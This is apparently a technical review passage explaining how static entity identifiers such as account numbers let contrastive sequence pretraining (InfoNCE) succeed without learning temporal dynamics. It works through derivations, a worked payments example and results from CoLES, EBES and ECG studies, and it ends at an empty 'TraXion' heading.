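# Shortcut learning in contrastive pretraining on sequences: static entity identifiers in place of temporal dynamics

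## Contrastive pretraining on sequences and the idea of a shortcut

Contrastive pretraining trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network learns to match pieces of data that belong together and to tell them apart from the rest. When the data are sequences, such as speech recordings, video clips, hospital records or lists of card payments, two pieces usually belong together because they come from the same sequence. Matching them is meant to teach the network how such sequences unfold. But if every piece carries a mark of its origin, such as an account number, a speaker's voice or the wallpaper behind a person on film, the network can match pieces by that mark and learn little else. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of solution a shortcut.

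### Pretraining, encoders and probes

Supervised training needs labelled examples, which are often scarce. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at the payments company Ant International, which had 24.5 million unlabelled payment histories for pretraining, while one of its wallet businesses had 732 confirmed cases of fraud or chargeback to train on. Self-supervised pretraining gets around the shortage by training a network on a made-up "pretext" task whose answers are already in the data. Engineers then adapt the network to the real task with whatever labels they have. *Towards Unified Approaches in Self-Supervised Event Stream Modeling* (Zólyomi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts pretext tasks into two families. In predictive tasks, the network fills in a hidden event or forecasts the next one; in contrastive tasks, it learns which sequences are alike.

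They keep the encoder, a function that turns a piece of data into a fixed-length list of numbers called its representation. In *Event sequence metric learning*, Babaev, Kireev and colleagues (2020) built a two-stage encoder for bank transactions. The first stage turns each transaction into a vector, and the second reads the vectors in order and condenses them into one vector for the whole sequence. Later stages that work from the representation alone cannot recover anything the encoder leaves out.

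An encoder's output is a list of several hundred numbers that is hard to interpret directly, so researchers test it with a probe. They freeze the encoder, train a small classifier or regressor on its outputs, and measure how well that small model predicts some property. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, did this for speech. They pretrained a network contrastively on 100 hours of recordings and then fitted linear classifiers to its 256-number output. One classifier identified the phone (one of 41 speech sounds) at each moment with 64.6 percent accuracy, compared with 27.6 percent for an untrained network of the same design and 74.6 percent for a fully supervised one. A second classifier identified the speaker, out of 251, with 97.4 percent accuracy, about a point below the supervised network, even though the pretraining had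 used no speaker labels.

When van den Oord and colleagues gave the phone classifier one hidden layer, its accuracy rose from 64.6 to 72.5 percent, so the representation contained much of the information that the linear probe had missed, in a form that a linear classifier could not use. A low probe score therefore does not prove that information is absent, and although a high score proves that it is present, the network may not have used it to solve the pretext task.

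### The contrastive recipe, step by step

Training starts from a batch of sequences, each from a different entity. An entity is whatever produced the sequence, such as a person, an account, a device, a speaker, a network connection or a single recorded episode. The procedure cuts several windows from each sequence, keeping the events in their original order. Babaev and colleagues usually chose the length and starting point of each window at random, so two windows may overlap.

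One window then serves as the anchor. Another window from the same sequence is a positive, which the network should match to the anchor, and the windows from all the other sequences in the batch are negatives, which it should tell apart from the anchor. In the experiments of Babaev and colleagues on predicting bank clients' age groups, a batch held five windows from each of 64 people, so each of the 320 windows had 4 positives and 315 possible negatives. The encoder turns every window into a vector, and a loss function measures how poorly the vectors match positives and separate negatives. After each batch, the training algorithm adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the loss.

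A common variant matches the past to the future. In the speech experiment, one network turned the recording into a vector for every 10 milliseconds, and a second network summarised the vectors so far into a context. The positive was a later vector, up to 12 steps (120 milliseconds) ahead. Han and colleagues used the oldest 60 percent of events in each payment history as a prefix. Given the prefix, the encoder had to pick out the statistical summary of that history's remaining events from the summaries of other histories in the batch. Predicting forward makes the task look more like forecasting, but the negatives still come from other entities unless the designer draws them from the anchor's own sequence, as van den Oord and colleagues did in some runs.

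### InfoNCE and the best possible score

The standard loss for this matching task is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced:

$$\mathcal{L}_N = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{f(x^{+},c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j,c)}\right]$$

Here $c$ is the context, the representation of the anchor. The candidates $x_1,\dots,x_N$ consist of one positive, $x^{+}$, and $N-1$ negatives. The function $f$ gives each candidate a positive score for how well it fits the context. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the positive, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many anchors and candidate sets. A network that scores all candidates alike assigns the positive a probability of $1/N$ and has a loss of $\log N$. As that probability rises towards 1, the loss falls towards zero. This is the same cross-entropy that ordinary classifiers minimise, applied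 to picking the positive out of $N$ candidates.

Van den Oord and colleagues defined $f$ as $\exp(z^{\top} W c)$, where $z$ is the encoded candidate and $W$ is a learned matrix, with a separate matrix for each number of steps ahead. Many later systems take the exponential of a similarity between two vectors. Han and colleagues scaled both vectors to length one, took their inner product and divided it by a constant called the temperature, which they set to 0.2. A lower temperature magnifies differences between candidates.

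What would a perfect scoring function look like? Suppose that the positive comes from $p(x\mid c)$, the distribution of futures that follow this particular context, and that each negative comes from $p(x)$, the distribution of futures in the data at large. Given the whole set $X$ of candidates in shuffled order, Bayes' rule yields the chance that candidate $i$ is the positive:

$$P(i\mid X,c)=\frac{p(x_i\mid c)\prod_{l\neq i}p(x_l)}{\sum_{j}p(x_j\mid c)\prod_{l\neq j}p(x_l)}=\frac{p(x_i\mid c)/p(x_i)}{\sum_{j}p(x_j\mid c)/p(x_j)}$$

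The second form follows on dividing top and bottom by the product of all the $p(x_l)$. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones, and they are equal when

$$f^{*}(x,c)\;\propto\;\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}.$$

So the best score is a density ratio, the probability of the future given the context divided by its overall probability. A ratio of 50 means this future is fifty times as likely after this context as in general. A stretch of silence that is about equally likely after any context gets a ratio near 1, however common it is. The best score does not depend on the number of negatives.

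The ratio has no term for order, timing or change. Any feature that makes a future more likely after this context than elsewhere raises it, whether that feature is a constant both halves share, such as an account number, or a pattern that develops over time. Van den Oord and colleagues prove that $\log N-\mathcal{L}_N$ is a lower bound on the mutual information between context and future, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Training raises this bound whatever the shared information is about. Their stated aim was to extract "slow features", which span many time steps, and a feature that never changes is the limiting case. Their examples were phonemes, intonation, objects in images and the story line of a book.

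The density-ratio result holds for InfoNCE, but not every contrastive method uses that loss. Babaev and colleagues mostly used an older margin loss, which penalises the distance between the members of a positive pair and penalises a negative pair only when its members are closer than a set margin. Zólyomi and colleagues list this method, later named CoLES, as using InfoNCE. The original paper does not support this, and *Beyond Isolated Clients* (2026), which builds on CoLES, also gives it a margin loss. The two losses have different optima, but both pull windows of one sequence together and push windows of different sequences apart.

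### What makes a solution a shortcut

The usual definition of a shortcut comes from supervised learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define it as a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. Of the rules that solve the training data, only some also solve new test data from the same source, and a high benchmark score shows only that a rule is one of these. This group includes both shortcuts and the intended solution. Their performance differs only on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended solution still works and shortcuts fail.

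Their example from medicine is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well by combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate.

A supervised shortcut fails at its own task once the data shift. In pretraining, the task is only a means of learning a representation, and the network can keep matching correctly even on entities it has never met, since they carry identifying marks too. The failure appears later, when someone needs the representation for a purpose that the mark does not serve. For pretraining, then, a shortcut is a feature that solves the training task but is not the intended one, and that fails when the intended one is needed. Pretraining also has no human labels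 to give some indication of what was intended. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and this applies with more force to a pretext task, which does not specify how the representation will be used.

Han and colleagues suspect a shortcut of this kind in payment data. Payment histories differ most visibly in how many transactions they contain, and a future with three transactions is easy to tell from one with three hundred. They therefore restricted the negatives to futures with a similar number of payments, similar amounts and similar timing. After fine-tuning on 10 percent of the wallet labels, the system caught 24.62 percent of the risk when it flagged the top-scoring 0.5 percent of traffic. With random negatives it caught 5.64 percent, less than the 14.62 percent it caught when pretraining used someone else's future as the positive match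 for every prefix. Each variant was pretrained only once, and Han and colleagues note that they did not probe which cues the encoder relied on, so the result is consistent with a shortcut through activity level but does not establish one.

### Static identifiers and temporal dynamics

A static identifier is any feature that stays constant within an entity and differs between entities, so it reveals which entity the data came from. An explicit identifier is recorded as a field, such as an account number, a device serial number or an IP address. An implicit identifier is carried by the signal itself, such as a voice, the background of a scene or a person's typical brain spectrum. *NetCoFi* (2026), a paper on classifying encrypted traffic, makes the same distinction for identifiers of a flow (the packets of one connection), and clears the IP address and port fields to weaken the explicit ones.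 Implicit identifiers can't be cleared this way because they aren't recorded in a field.

Static fields occur even in well-prepared data. In *TREASURE*, Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) describe Visa's payment log, where entries from all cards are interleaved. Once they group the entries by card, some columns (card number, issuing bank, type of card) are constant and others (merchant, amount) vary. They give the static and varying columns separate input modules, arguing that specialised modules work better and run more efficiently. Their model learns mainly by predicting the next transaction and does not have to match windows of the same card. Some static columns also don't identify a single card. Many cards share an issuing bank, for example, so the bank only narrows down which card it could be.

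The pretraining is meant to capture temporal dynamics, or how an entity's state changes over time. Han and colleagues give two examples from fraud. In evasion, someone whose card has been refused tries again with another card or from another device, often within minutes. In account warming, someone makes weeks of ordinary-looking purchases before misusing the account. Both patterns consist in the order and pace of events, and either could occur on any account. A single field can hold information about both identity and dynamics. For example, a card number that stays the same helps to identify the user, while a switch to a new number just after a refusal is part of the dynamics.

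Training a model to match windows from the same entity may not favour learning that entity's dynamics. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Taxonomies, Training, and Applications of Event Stream Modelling*, review the same method for hospital records, with two stretches of one patient's history as the positive pair and other patients' histories as negatives. They write that it encourages the model to learn patient-specific features that remain stable over time, and recommend next-event prediction for learning temporal dynamics.

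### A payments log as running example

An invented payments log makes the problem concrete. It covers 10,000 accounts, and every event has five fields. A few lines might look like this:

| Time | Account number | Home-city code | Merchant category | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 08:02 | 4417 | 23 | Café | 3.20 |
| Mon 08:05 | 9051 | 07 | Fuel | 48.00 |
| Mon 18:40 | 4417 | 23 | Grocery | 31.75 |
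| Tue 08:04 | 4417 | 23 | Café | 3.20 |
| Tue 23:10 | 9051 | 07 | Electronics | 899.00 |
| Tue 23:12 | 9051 | 07 | Electronics | 450.00 |

The account number is the strongest explicit identifier because it is constant within an account and different for every other. The home-city code is also explicit, but weaker, because many accounts share a city. Merchant category, amount and time vary from event to event, but they can still contain an implicit identifier. For example, the holder of account 4417 buys the same coffee at about the same time each morning, and this habit would identify the account even without the account number and city code. Real systems often omit the account number. For a credit card, Babaev and colleagues list only amount, currency, country, time, date and merchant type.

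Pretraining follows the recipe above, with two windows from one account as the anchor and positive, and windows from other accounts as negatives. The encoder is meant to learn the order and timing of events. If it did, it would represent the two late-night electronics purchases on account 9051, made two minutes apart, as a break from the account's earlier activity. It would do the same for a similar burst on an account not seen in training.

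## Why an entity identifier is enough to solve the contrastive objective

On the payments log, an encoder could copy the account number into its output, ignore everything else and still match windows almost perfectly. Two windows from account 4417 would get the same vector, and windows from other accounts would get different ones. This works if the identifier is constant within an entity, differs between the entities in a batch, remains in both windows and can be read by the encoder. The loss can then come close to its minimum even though the encoder represents no temporal dynamics.

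### The four conditions and how each can fail

Constancy ensures that the anchor and its positive agree, but it need not be exact. No part of a Rubik's Cube stays fixed for a whole solve, but each move leaves much of the cube unchanged. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (Ziarko, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) reports that on well-shuffled cubes, counting the positions at which two states differ separates positive from negative pairs with 90 percent accuracy. In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) added a noise pattern to short videos of a moving dot and varied how long the pattern lasted. With negatives from other videos, a probe for the dot's position did steadily worse as the pattern lasted longer, and it approached random guessing once the pattern was fixed. A feature therefore works as an identifier to the extent that it stays the same between anchor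 and positive, with no sharp threshold.

The identifier must also differ between the candidates the network has to choose from in a batch. If every window in a batch came from one city, the city code would be useless for that batch, even if it separates accounts well in the rest of the data. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves a strong version of this for an idealised setting with unlimited negatives. If the anchor, the positive and the negatives all share a feature, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature, meaning that its outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. The condition held only partly in the speech experiment of van den Oord and colleagues, because the default negatives included other moments of the anchor's own recording, which no encoder could reject by voice.

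The identifier helps only if both windows contain it, so deleting the account number from one window makes the number useless for matching. If a random mask independently hides the number in half of all windows, both members of a positive pair keep it only a quarter of the time. But deleting one identifier leaves the others in place. In the Ant International system, for example, the summaries of later payments have little room for an account number but can easily hold the account's usual level of activity.

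Finally, the encoder must be able to read the identifier. This condition rarely fails unless the field is missing from the input. If the input layer assigns each account number its own random vector, two windows from one account share that vector before training starts, so the network does not have to learn anything about account numbers to use them. A faint identifier can also be enough. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) points out that a powerful network can magnify a small difference between unpaired samples without limit, so that "one discernible difference suffices to optimize the objective".

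Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled maze, meets all four conditions. Ziarko and colleagues trained an encoder contrastively on records of solved puzzles. Two states from the same record formed a positive pair, and states from other records, which typically had different walls, served as negatives. The encoder matched states from the same record almost perfectly from nearly the start of training, but the distances between its vectors corresponded poorly to the number of moves between states. The same happened in Digit Jumper, a game played on a fixed grid of numbers.

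### A constant part and a changing part

Ziarko and colleagues write each state as $s=(c,f)$, where the context $c$ stays constant over the whole sequence and $f$ changes from step to step. In Sokoban, $c$ is the positions of the walls and targets, and $f$ is the positions of the player and the boxes. In the payments log, $c$ is the account number and the home-city code, and $f$ is the merchants, amounts and times in the window.

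The best possible InfoNCE score is the density ratio $p(s^{+}\mid s)/p(s^{+})$. With $s^{+}=(c^{+},f^{+})$ and a discrete $c$, this ratio splits in two. A true positive must have $c^{+}=c$, so its probability given the anchor is $p(f^{+}\mid f,c)$ if the contexts agree and zero if they do not. In the data at large, its probability is $p(c^{+})\,p(f^{+}\mid c^{+})$. Dividing one by the other gives

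$$\frac{p(s^{+}\mid s)}{p(s^{+})}=\frac{\mathbf{1}[c^{+}=c]}{p(c)}\cdot\frac{p(f^{+}\mid f,c)}{p(f^{+}\mid c)},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[c^{+}=c]$ is 1 when the contexts agree and 0 otherwise. The left-hand factor checks identity. With 10,000 equally likely accounts, it is 10,000 for a candidate from the anchor's account and zero for every other candidate. The right-hand factor measures temporal dynamics: how much likelier these later events are after this particular window than in this account generally. Since the identity check has already ruled out every other account, the dynamics can only affect the choice between candidates from the same account. If the batch holds just one such candidate, they affect nothing.

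Averaging the logarithm of the ratio over positive pairs gives the mutual information between the two states. The average of $\log 1/p(c)$ is the entropy $H(C)$, the amount of information needed to specify which entity it is. The average of the other logarithm is the information that $f$ and $f^{+}$ share once $c$ is known. So

$$I(S;S^{+})=H(C)+I(F;F^{+}\mid C).$$

The chain rule for mutual information gives the same result. It splits $I(S;S^{+})$ into $I(S;C)+I(S;F^{+}\mid C)$, and because $S$ contains $C$, these terms equal $H(C)$ and $I(F;F^{+}\mid C)$. If $c$ is continuous and both windows reproduce it exactly, as with a fixed pattern of pixel noise, the shared information is infinite.

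Van den Oord and colleagues chose targets several steps ahead so that the network would rely less on local detail and more on global structure. A longer gap between the windows tends to shrink $I(F;F^{+}\mid C)$ but leaves $H(C)$ unchanged, so identity becomes a larger share of the information the two windows have in common.

### Why the identifier can use up the whole bound

InfoNCE cannot measure all of this information. Since the loss is never negative, its lower bound on the mutual information, $\log N-\mathcal{L}_N$, can never exceed $\log N$. The original derivation of the bound used an approximation. Poole, Ozair and colleagues gave the first exact proof in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019), and noted that the bound is loose whenever the true mutual information exceeds $\log N$.

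In the payments log, the account number alone has an entropy of $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.21 nats (a nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural). With 256 candidates, InfoNCE can measure at most $\ln 256$, or 5.55 nats, so the identifier contains more information than the loss can measure. If the dynamics added another 3 nats, the total would rise to 12.21 nats, but the ceiling would still be 5.55.

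A different estimator would not remove the problem. McAllester (2018) proves in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that any high-confidence lower bound on mutual information that uses $N$ samples and makes no assumptions about the distribution can grow no faster than $\ln N$. Ozair and colleagues conclude that certifying a given amount of information takes a number of samples exponential in that amount. They expect encoders trained this way to capture only a few of the factors that vary in the data. For instance, successive video frames share more information when the scene contains more objects, but modelling a few objects is enough to pick out the right frame.

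The proof of the bound also assumes that negatives are drawn independently from the overall distribution. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) shows that without independence, the InfoNCE estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the mutual information. Many batches break this assumption because they contain each entity only once. The loss still works for training on such batches, but it no longer measures shared information. In an extreme case, 99 percent of accounts are in one city, 1 percent are in another, and the windows share nothing but the city. The true mutual information is then the city's entropy, 0.056 nats. If the designer always pairs the positive with a single negative from the other city, an encoder that encodes the city has zero loss, and $\log N-\mathcal{L}_N$ is 0.69 nats, twelve times the true value.

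### The payments log in numbers

Suppose that each anchor has 256 candidates, one positive and 255 negatives, and that each negative comes from one of the 10,000 accounts at random. An encoder that reads only the account number gives the same score to every candidate from the anchor's account and rules out the rest. If $K$ of the negatives happen to come from that account, the positive gets a probability of $1/(1+K)$. The average loss is therefore

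$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}[\ln(1+K)],\qquad K\sim\mathrm{Binomial}\!\left(255,\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right).$$

For 97.5 percent of anchors, $K$ is zero and so is the loss. About 2.5 percent have one negative from their own account and a loss of $\ln 2$, which adds 0.0172 nats to the average. Two or more such negatives are rare and add only 0.0004. The total is 0.0176 nats, compared with 5.55 for guessing, so the account number alone is enough to remove 99.7 percent of the initial loss. If the batch contains each account only once, as in the basic recipe, the reduction is 100 percent.

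The city code lowers the loss less. With 50 equally common cities, an anchor has about five negatives from its own city on average, and the same formula gives a loss of 1.73 nats. If an account number switches to a random other value between the two windows in 5 percent of pairs, the lowest loss it allows rises to 0.30 nats, nearly all of it from those pairs.

| What the encoder reads | Lowest average loss (nats) | Average probability given to the positive |
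|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.55 | 0.4% |
| City code, 50 values | 1.73 | 19% |
| Account number, changing in 5% of pairs | 0.30 | 94% |
| Account number | 0.018 | 99% |

An encoder could remove most of the 1.73 nats of loss left by the city code without using temporal dynamics if other static features were available. For example, if each account also had a favourite merchant, one of 200 equally common and unrelated to the city, city and merchant together would have 10,000 combinations. An encoder that read both would reduce the loss to 0.018 nats without the account number. Weak identifiers can combine in this way, so removing the strongest one does not necessarily force the encoder to use the order and timing of events.

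Larger batches help only when they are large compared with the number of entities. With 65,536 candidates, an anchor would have between six and seven negatives from its own account on average, and matching on the account number alone would leave a loss of about 2.0 nats. A payment company with millions of accounts would need a batch of millions to get the same effect.

### How much gradient is left for temporal dynamics

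Training changes an encoder only through the gradient, the direction and size of the adjustment that would reduce the loss. Robinson and colleagues give its form for InfoNCE with inner-product scores. Let $v$ be the anchor's vector, $v^{+}$ the positive's, $v_j^{-}$ that of negative $j$, and $\tau$ the temperature. If the network currently gives the positive a probability of $P^{+}$ and negative $j$ a probability of $P_j$, then

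$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial v^{+}}=-(1-P^{+})\,\frac{v}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial v_j^{-}}=P_j\,\frac{v}{\tau}.$$

Training pulls the positive towards the anchor in proportion to the total probability that the network assigns to the negatives, and pushes each negative away in proportion to that negative's probability. Both effects fall to zero when $P^{+}$, the probability assigned to the positive, reaches 1.

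$1-P^{+}$ is 0.996 for an untrained network that guesses, and averages 0.0126, about 79 times less, for one that reads the account number. The second network's value is zero for the 97.5 percent of anchors with no negative from their own account, so the other 2.5 percent supply the whole average. For those anchors, the network has to separate two windows of one account, and only features that change within the account can help. Temporal dynamics therefore get their whole training signal from these accidental collisions, and learning the dynamics perfectly could reduce the loss by at most 0.0176 nats.

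These figures assume that scores can grow without limit, but many systems scale vectors to length one, which caps the score at $e^{1/\tau}$. With a temperature of 0.2, 256 candidates and a single encoder for all windows, the loss cannot fall below about 1.0 nat, whatever features the encoder uses. An encoder that reads only the account number and gives different accounts perpendicular vectors comes within 0.01 nats of that floor. A training curve may therefore level off well above zero, which does not mean that the remaining loss rewards dynamics.

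### What changes when the identifier is held fixed

If the identifier solves the task because it differs between candidates, the obvious change is to draw negatives that share it. Let $X$ and $X^{+}$ be the two windows. Expanding the information that $X^{+}$ shares with $X$ and $C$ together, in either order, gives

$$I(X^{+};X)+I(X^{+};C\mid X)=I(X^{+};C)+I(X^{+};X\mid C),$$

and rearranging this gives

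$$I(X;X^{+}\mid C)=I(X;X^{+})+I(X^{+};C\mid X)-I(X^{+};C).$$

The left-hand side is the information the windows still share once the entity is known. The middle term on the right is the information the second window adds about the entity beyond the first. Ziarko and colleagues assume that this term is zero, meaning that $X^{+}$ and $C$ are independent given $X$. This holds whenever a single window fully determines $C$, as in Sokoban, where every state shows all the walls. Under this assumption, the conditional mutual information is the ordinary mutual information minus $I(X^{+};C)$, the part that concerns identity. For states of the form $(c,f)$, the subtracted part is $H(C)$, which leaves $I(F;F^{+}\mid C)$, as in the earlier decomposition.

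An implicit identifier usually breaks this assumption. If the log omits account numbers and cities, only spending habits distinguish the accounts. A window of three purchases then gives some information about which account it came from, and a second window adds more, so the middle term is positive. The formula still holds, and it shows how habits can solve the task in place of dynamics. Suppose each customer chooses every purchase at random from their own fixed set of preferences, regardless of what they bought before. Once the customer is known, one window gives no information about another, so $I(X;X^{+}\mid C)$ is zero and there are no dynamics to learn. But $I(X;X^{+})$ is positive because both windows reflect the same preferences, and a contrastive encoder could match them well.

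Changing only the negatives lets InfoNCE target the conditional quantity. Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning*, prove that if the negatives come from the distribution given some known part of the context, the loss yields a valid lower bound on the information shared beyond that part. If $C$ is the known part, the best score becomes $p(x^{+}\mid x,c)/p(x^{+}\mid c)$. The identity check gives the same result for every candidate, so it cancels. The ceiling is still the logarithm of the number of candidates, but identity no longer counts toward it. Ziarko and colleagues make the same argument for their method, though the objective printed in their paper averages the probability given to the positive and omits the logarithm. The bound needs the logarithm because that average is $1/N$, which is more than zero,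 even when the windows share no information.

Gulati and Nemenman generalise the point by treating every choice of negatives as a choice of what to condition on. Standard designs of the kind they studied take negatives from other trajectories at the same time step, so they bound the predictive information conditional on time. Negatives from other times in the same trajectory bound it conditional on the trajectory. Neither choice gives the unconditional predictive information. In practice, conditioning on the entity chiefly requires enough variation within each sequence to supply useful negatives, and experiments with same-entity negatives have had mixed results.

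Ziarko and colleagues checked the theory by estimating $I(X;X^{+}\mid C)$ from trained representations in Sokoban and Digit Jumper. The estimate rose when some negatives came from the anchor's own sequence, but not when all came from other sequences. The estimates are rough because the method required compressing each representation to three dimensions.

### A solution that exists need not be the one training finds

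An encoder can reach a low loss by representing the account number alone, but a low loss doesn't require it to ignore the temporal dynamics. An encoder that represented both would have a loss at least as low, and up to 0.0176 nats lower. Robinson and colleagues prove a similar result for images, in an idealised setting where both members of a positive pair keep all of the features. For any one feature, some encoders with the lowest possible loss suppress it and others represent it.

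Under some conditions, the loss favors encoders that give less weight to what varies within a positive pair. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky et al., 2026) studies hidden variables on a sphere, where positive pairs share one part $u$ exactly while another part $v$ varies. It proves that an encoder that slightly shrinks $v$ relative to $u$ has a lower loss than any encoder that preserves the distances between points. Shrinking $v$ brings positives closer together and, at first, barely reduces their separation from the negatives. The theorem compares the losses of different encoders as the number of negatives goes to infinity. It does not show that the best encoder discards $v$ altogether, and the paper states that it does not describe how training proceeds.

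In their experiments, the outcome depended strongly on the network. They used five different processes to generate observations from points on a sphere, trained encoders with InfoNCE, and measured how well a linear map could recover the original points, with 1 meaning perfect recovery. When all coordinates varied within positive pairs, a general-purpose network scored at least 0.99 every time. When they held one coordinate fixed, it scored between 0.05 and 0.25 on four of the processes and 0.72 on the fifth, with large differences between runs. With the same loss and the same kind of pairs, an encoder whose structure mirrored the generating process scored between 0.88 and 1.00 on the four processes for which they could build one.

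In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) found the same dependence in experiments with real images and text. With the same augmentations, different architectures and training algorithms reached similar contrastive losses, but their representations performed very differently on downstream tasks. The loss and the way pairs are formed are therefore not enough to establish whether a particular encoder relies on identity, because that also depends on which features the network can represent easily and which it learns first.

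## When entity identity is a shortcut and when it is the goal

Whether entity identity is a shortcut depends on what the encoder is for. An encoder that recognises an account but ignores the order of its payments would make a poor fraud detector, though it might still predict the account holder's age well. Several established methods pair windows from the same person so that the encoder learns what stays constant about that person.

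### Methods that set out to learn identity

Speaker recognition is the clearest case where entity identity is the goal. A system that verifies a caller has to keep whatever distinguishes the voice and disregard the words. Babaev and colleagues describe a supervised loss for this task that pulls each utterance's vector towards the average of that speaker's vectors and pushes it away from the most similar average among the other speakers. Contrastive pretraining has much the same structure, but it groups vectors by the sequence they come from instead of by speaker label.

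*CoLES* (Babaev, Ovsov and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to bank clients, treating each one as a hidden random process that generates a sequence of events. It trains the encoder to recognise when two sequences come from the same process. The bank has only one sequence per client, so *CoLES* uses random slices of it in place of separate samples.

This works only if a client's events repeat, which they checked by comparing the mix of event types in pairs of slices that shared no events. Slices from the same sequence typically differed less than slices from different sequences. The pattern held for card payments, shop purchases and records of children playing an educational game, but not for ordinary text, which they included as a contrast. CoLES therefore depends by design on an implicit static identifier, the client's usual mix of events. *Uniting contrastive and generative learning for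 event sequences models* (2024) similarly finds that CoLES vectors tend to represent the global properties of a sequence.

To test the vectors, Babaev and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a decision-tree model on its output. CoLES beat the other self-supervised methods on four of five datasets and roughly tied on the fifth. One of those other methods, sequence-order prediction, trains the network to classify whether two consecutive slices from one client are in the right order. Because both slices come from the same client, identity cannot help with this task. Its vectors predicted which of four age groups a client belonged to with 49.3 percent accuracy, compared with 63.8 percent for CoLES, and they came last or second to last on every dataset. This fits the idea that the targets depended mainly on who the client was, although order prediction may simply be a weak training task.

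In the bank's own tests, CoLES also did better than the existing features when the task concerned a lasting trait. In judging whether two companies belonged to the same holding group, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking) rose from 0.92 with the existing features to 0.97 with CoLES. In predicting which retail customers would leave, CoLES alone scored 0.65, against 0.74 for the existing features, which also drew on data other than transactions. On a public dataset of departing customers, however, CoLES scored 0.843 and hand-made features scored 0.825. Paparrizos and Liu, in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2022 Paper*, obtained values similar to the published ones and the same ranking of methods.

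### Traits, future events and order

*EBES* (Osin, Udovichenko and colleagues, 2024) is a larger comparison that separates predicting lasting traits from predicting future events. It tested nine models on ten datasets and trained each final model 20 times. The table compares a recurrent network trained only on labels with CoLES, pretrained and then fine-tuned on the same labels. The last column gives the relative change in the CoLES score after shuffling all but the last events in the test sequences. The first three rows show accuracy and the rest show area under the ROC curve.

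| Dataset | Target | Labels only | CoLES, fine-tuned | Effect of shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (card payments) | Age group | 62.6% | 63.4% | −1.6% |
| Retail (purchases) | Age group | 54.3% | 55.3% | −1.6% |
| Pendulum (simulated) | Air resistance | 68.3% | 74.0% | −84.5% |
| MBD (bank clients) | Later purchases | 0.827 | 0.826 | −0.1% |
| Taobao (online shop) | Later purchase | 0.713 | 0.713 | −0.5% |
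| BPI17 (loan requests) | Offer accepted | 0.754 | 0.742 | −4.7% |
| PhysioNet 2012 (hospital) | Death | 0.846 | 0.840 | −2.4% |
| MIMIC-III (hospital) | Death | 0.901 | 0.902 | −1.9% |

Pretraining improved accuracy on all three traits but gave no significant gain on any of the five future events, and scores were slightly lower on three of them. Osin and colleagues attribute the difference to CoLES treating all slices of a sequence as members of one class.

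The shuffling results complicate this explanation. Shuffling events made almost no difference on MBD and Taobao, so the model made little use of their order to predict future purchases. When Osin and colleagues retrained a recurrent network without timestamps, its score fell by 0.9 percent on MBD and 3.9 percent on Taobao, so timing mattered somewhat. Shuffling the events as well caused no significant further drop. Predicting a future target therefore does not necessarily require the encoder to represent temporal dynamics in any detail, and CoLES may have failed to help for another reason, such as an ample supply of labels.

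The pendulum task is unusual because its target, air resistance, is constant throughout a simulated recording but can be inferred only from how the swing changes. Shuffling cut accuracy to about 11 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten equally common classes. Yet pretraining on pairs from the same recording raised accuracy by almost six points. Matching by identity can therefore reward an encoder for learning dynamics when the dynamics distinguish one entity from another. Problems arise when an easier constant, such as an account number, is also available.

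### Heartbeats and the gap between two windows

Medical researchers have also used identity to define positive pairs. In *CLOCS*, Kiyasseh, Zhu and Clifton (2020) pretrained encoders on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They defined a positive pair as two pieces of data from the same patient, and wanted patient-specific representations that doctors could use to find similar patients. However, they mainly tested the encoders on classifying arrhythmias, which are abnormal heart rhythms.

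In one version, the positive pair consisted of two adjacent segments, each 5 or 10 seconds long depending on the dataset. SimCLR, the comparison method, paired two distorted copies of one segment. Kiyasseh and colleagues tried various distortions with both methods and trained a linear classifier on the frozen vectors. Even with the least helpful distortion, their method reached an area under the curve of 0.661, while SimCLR reached 0.636 at best. No patient appeared in both the training and the test set. Kiyasseh and colleagues credit the pairing across time and patients, but the experiment does not separate their effects. Different recordings of one patient formed a pair only when both happened to be in the same batch, so adjacent segments of a single recording may account for most of the gain.

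Which features stay constant across a pair of windows depends on the time between them. Over a few seconds, a patient's identity and current heart rhythm both usually stay the same. The encoder can use either to match the windows, and the loss does not push it to discard the rhythm. Kiyasseh and colleagues warn that recordings share less if they were taken years apart, or if one comes from a patient at rest and the other from a stress test. If an arrhythmia began between two recordings, only the later one would contain it, and matching them would push the encoder to ignore it. The method could then represent the patient well but the disease poorly.

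### TraXion: identity as both input and target

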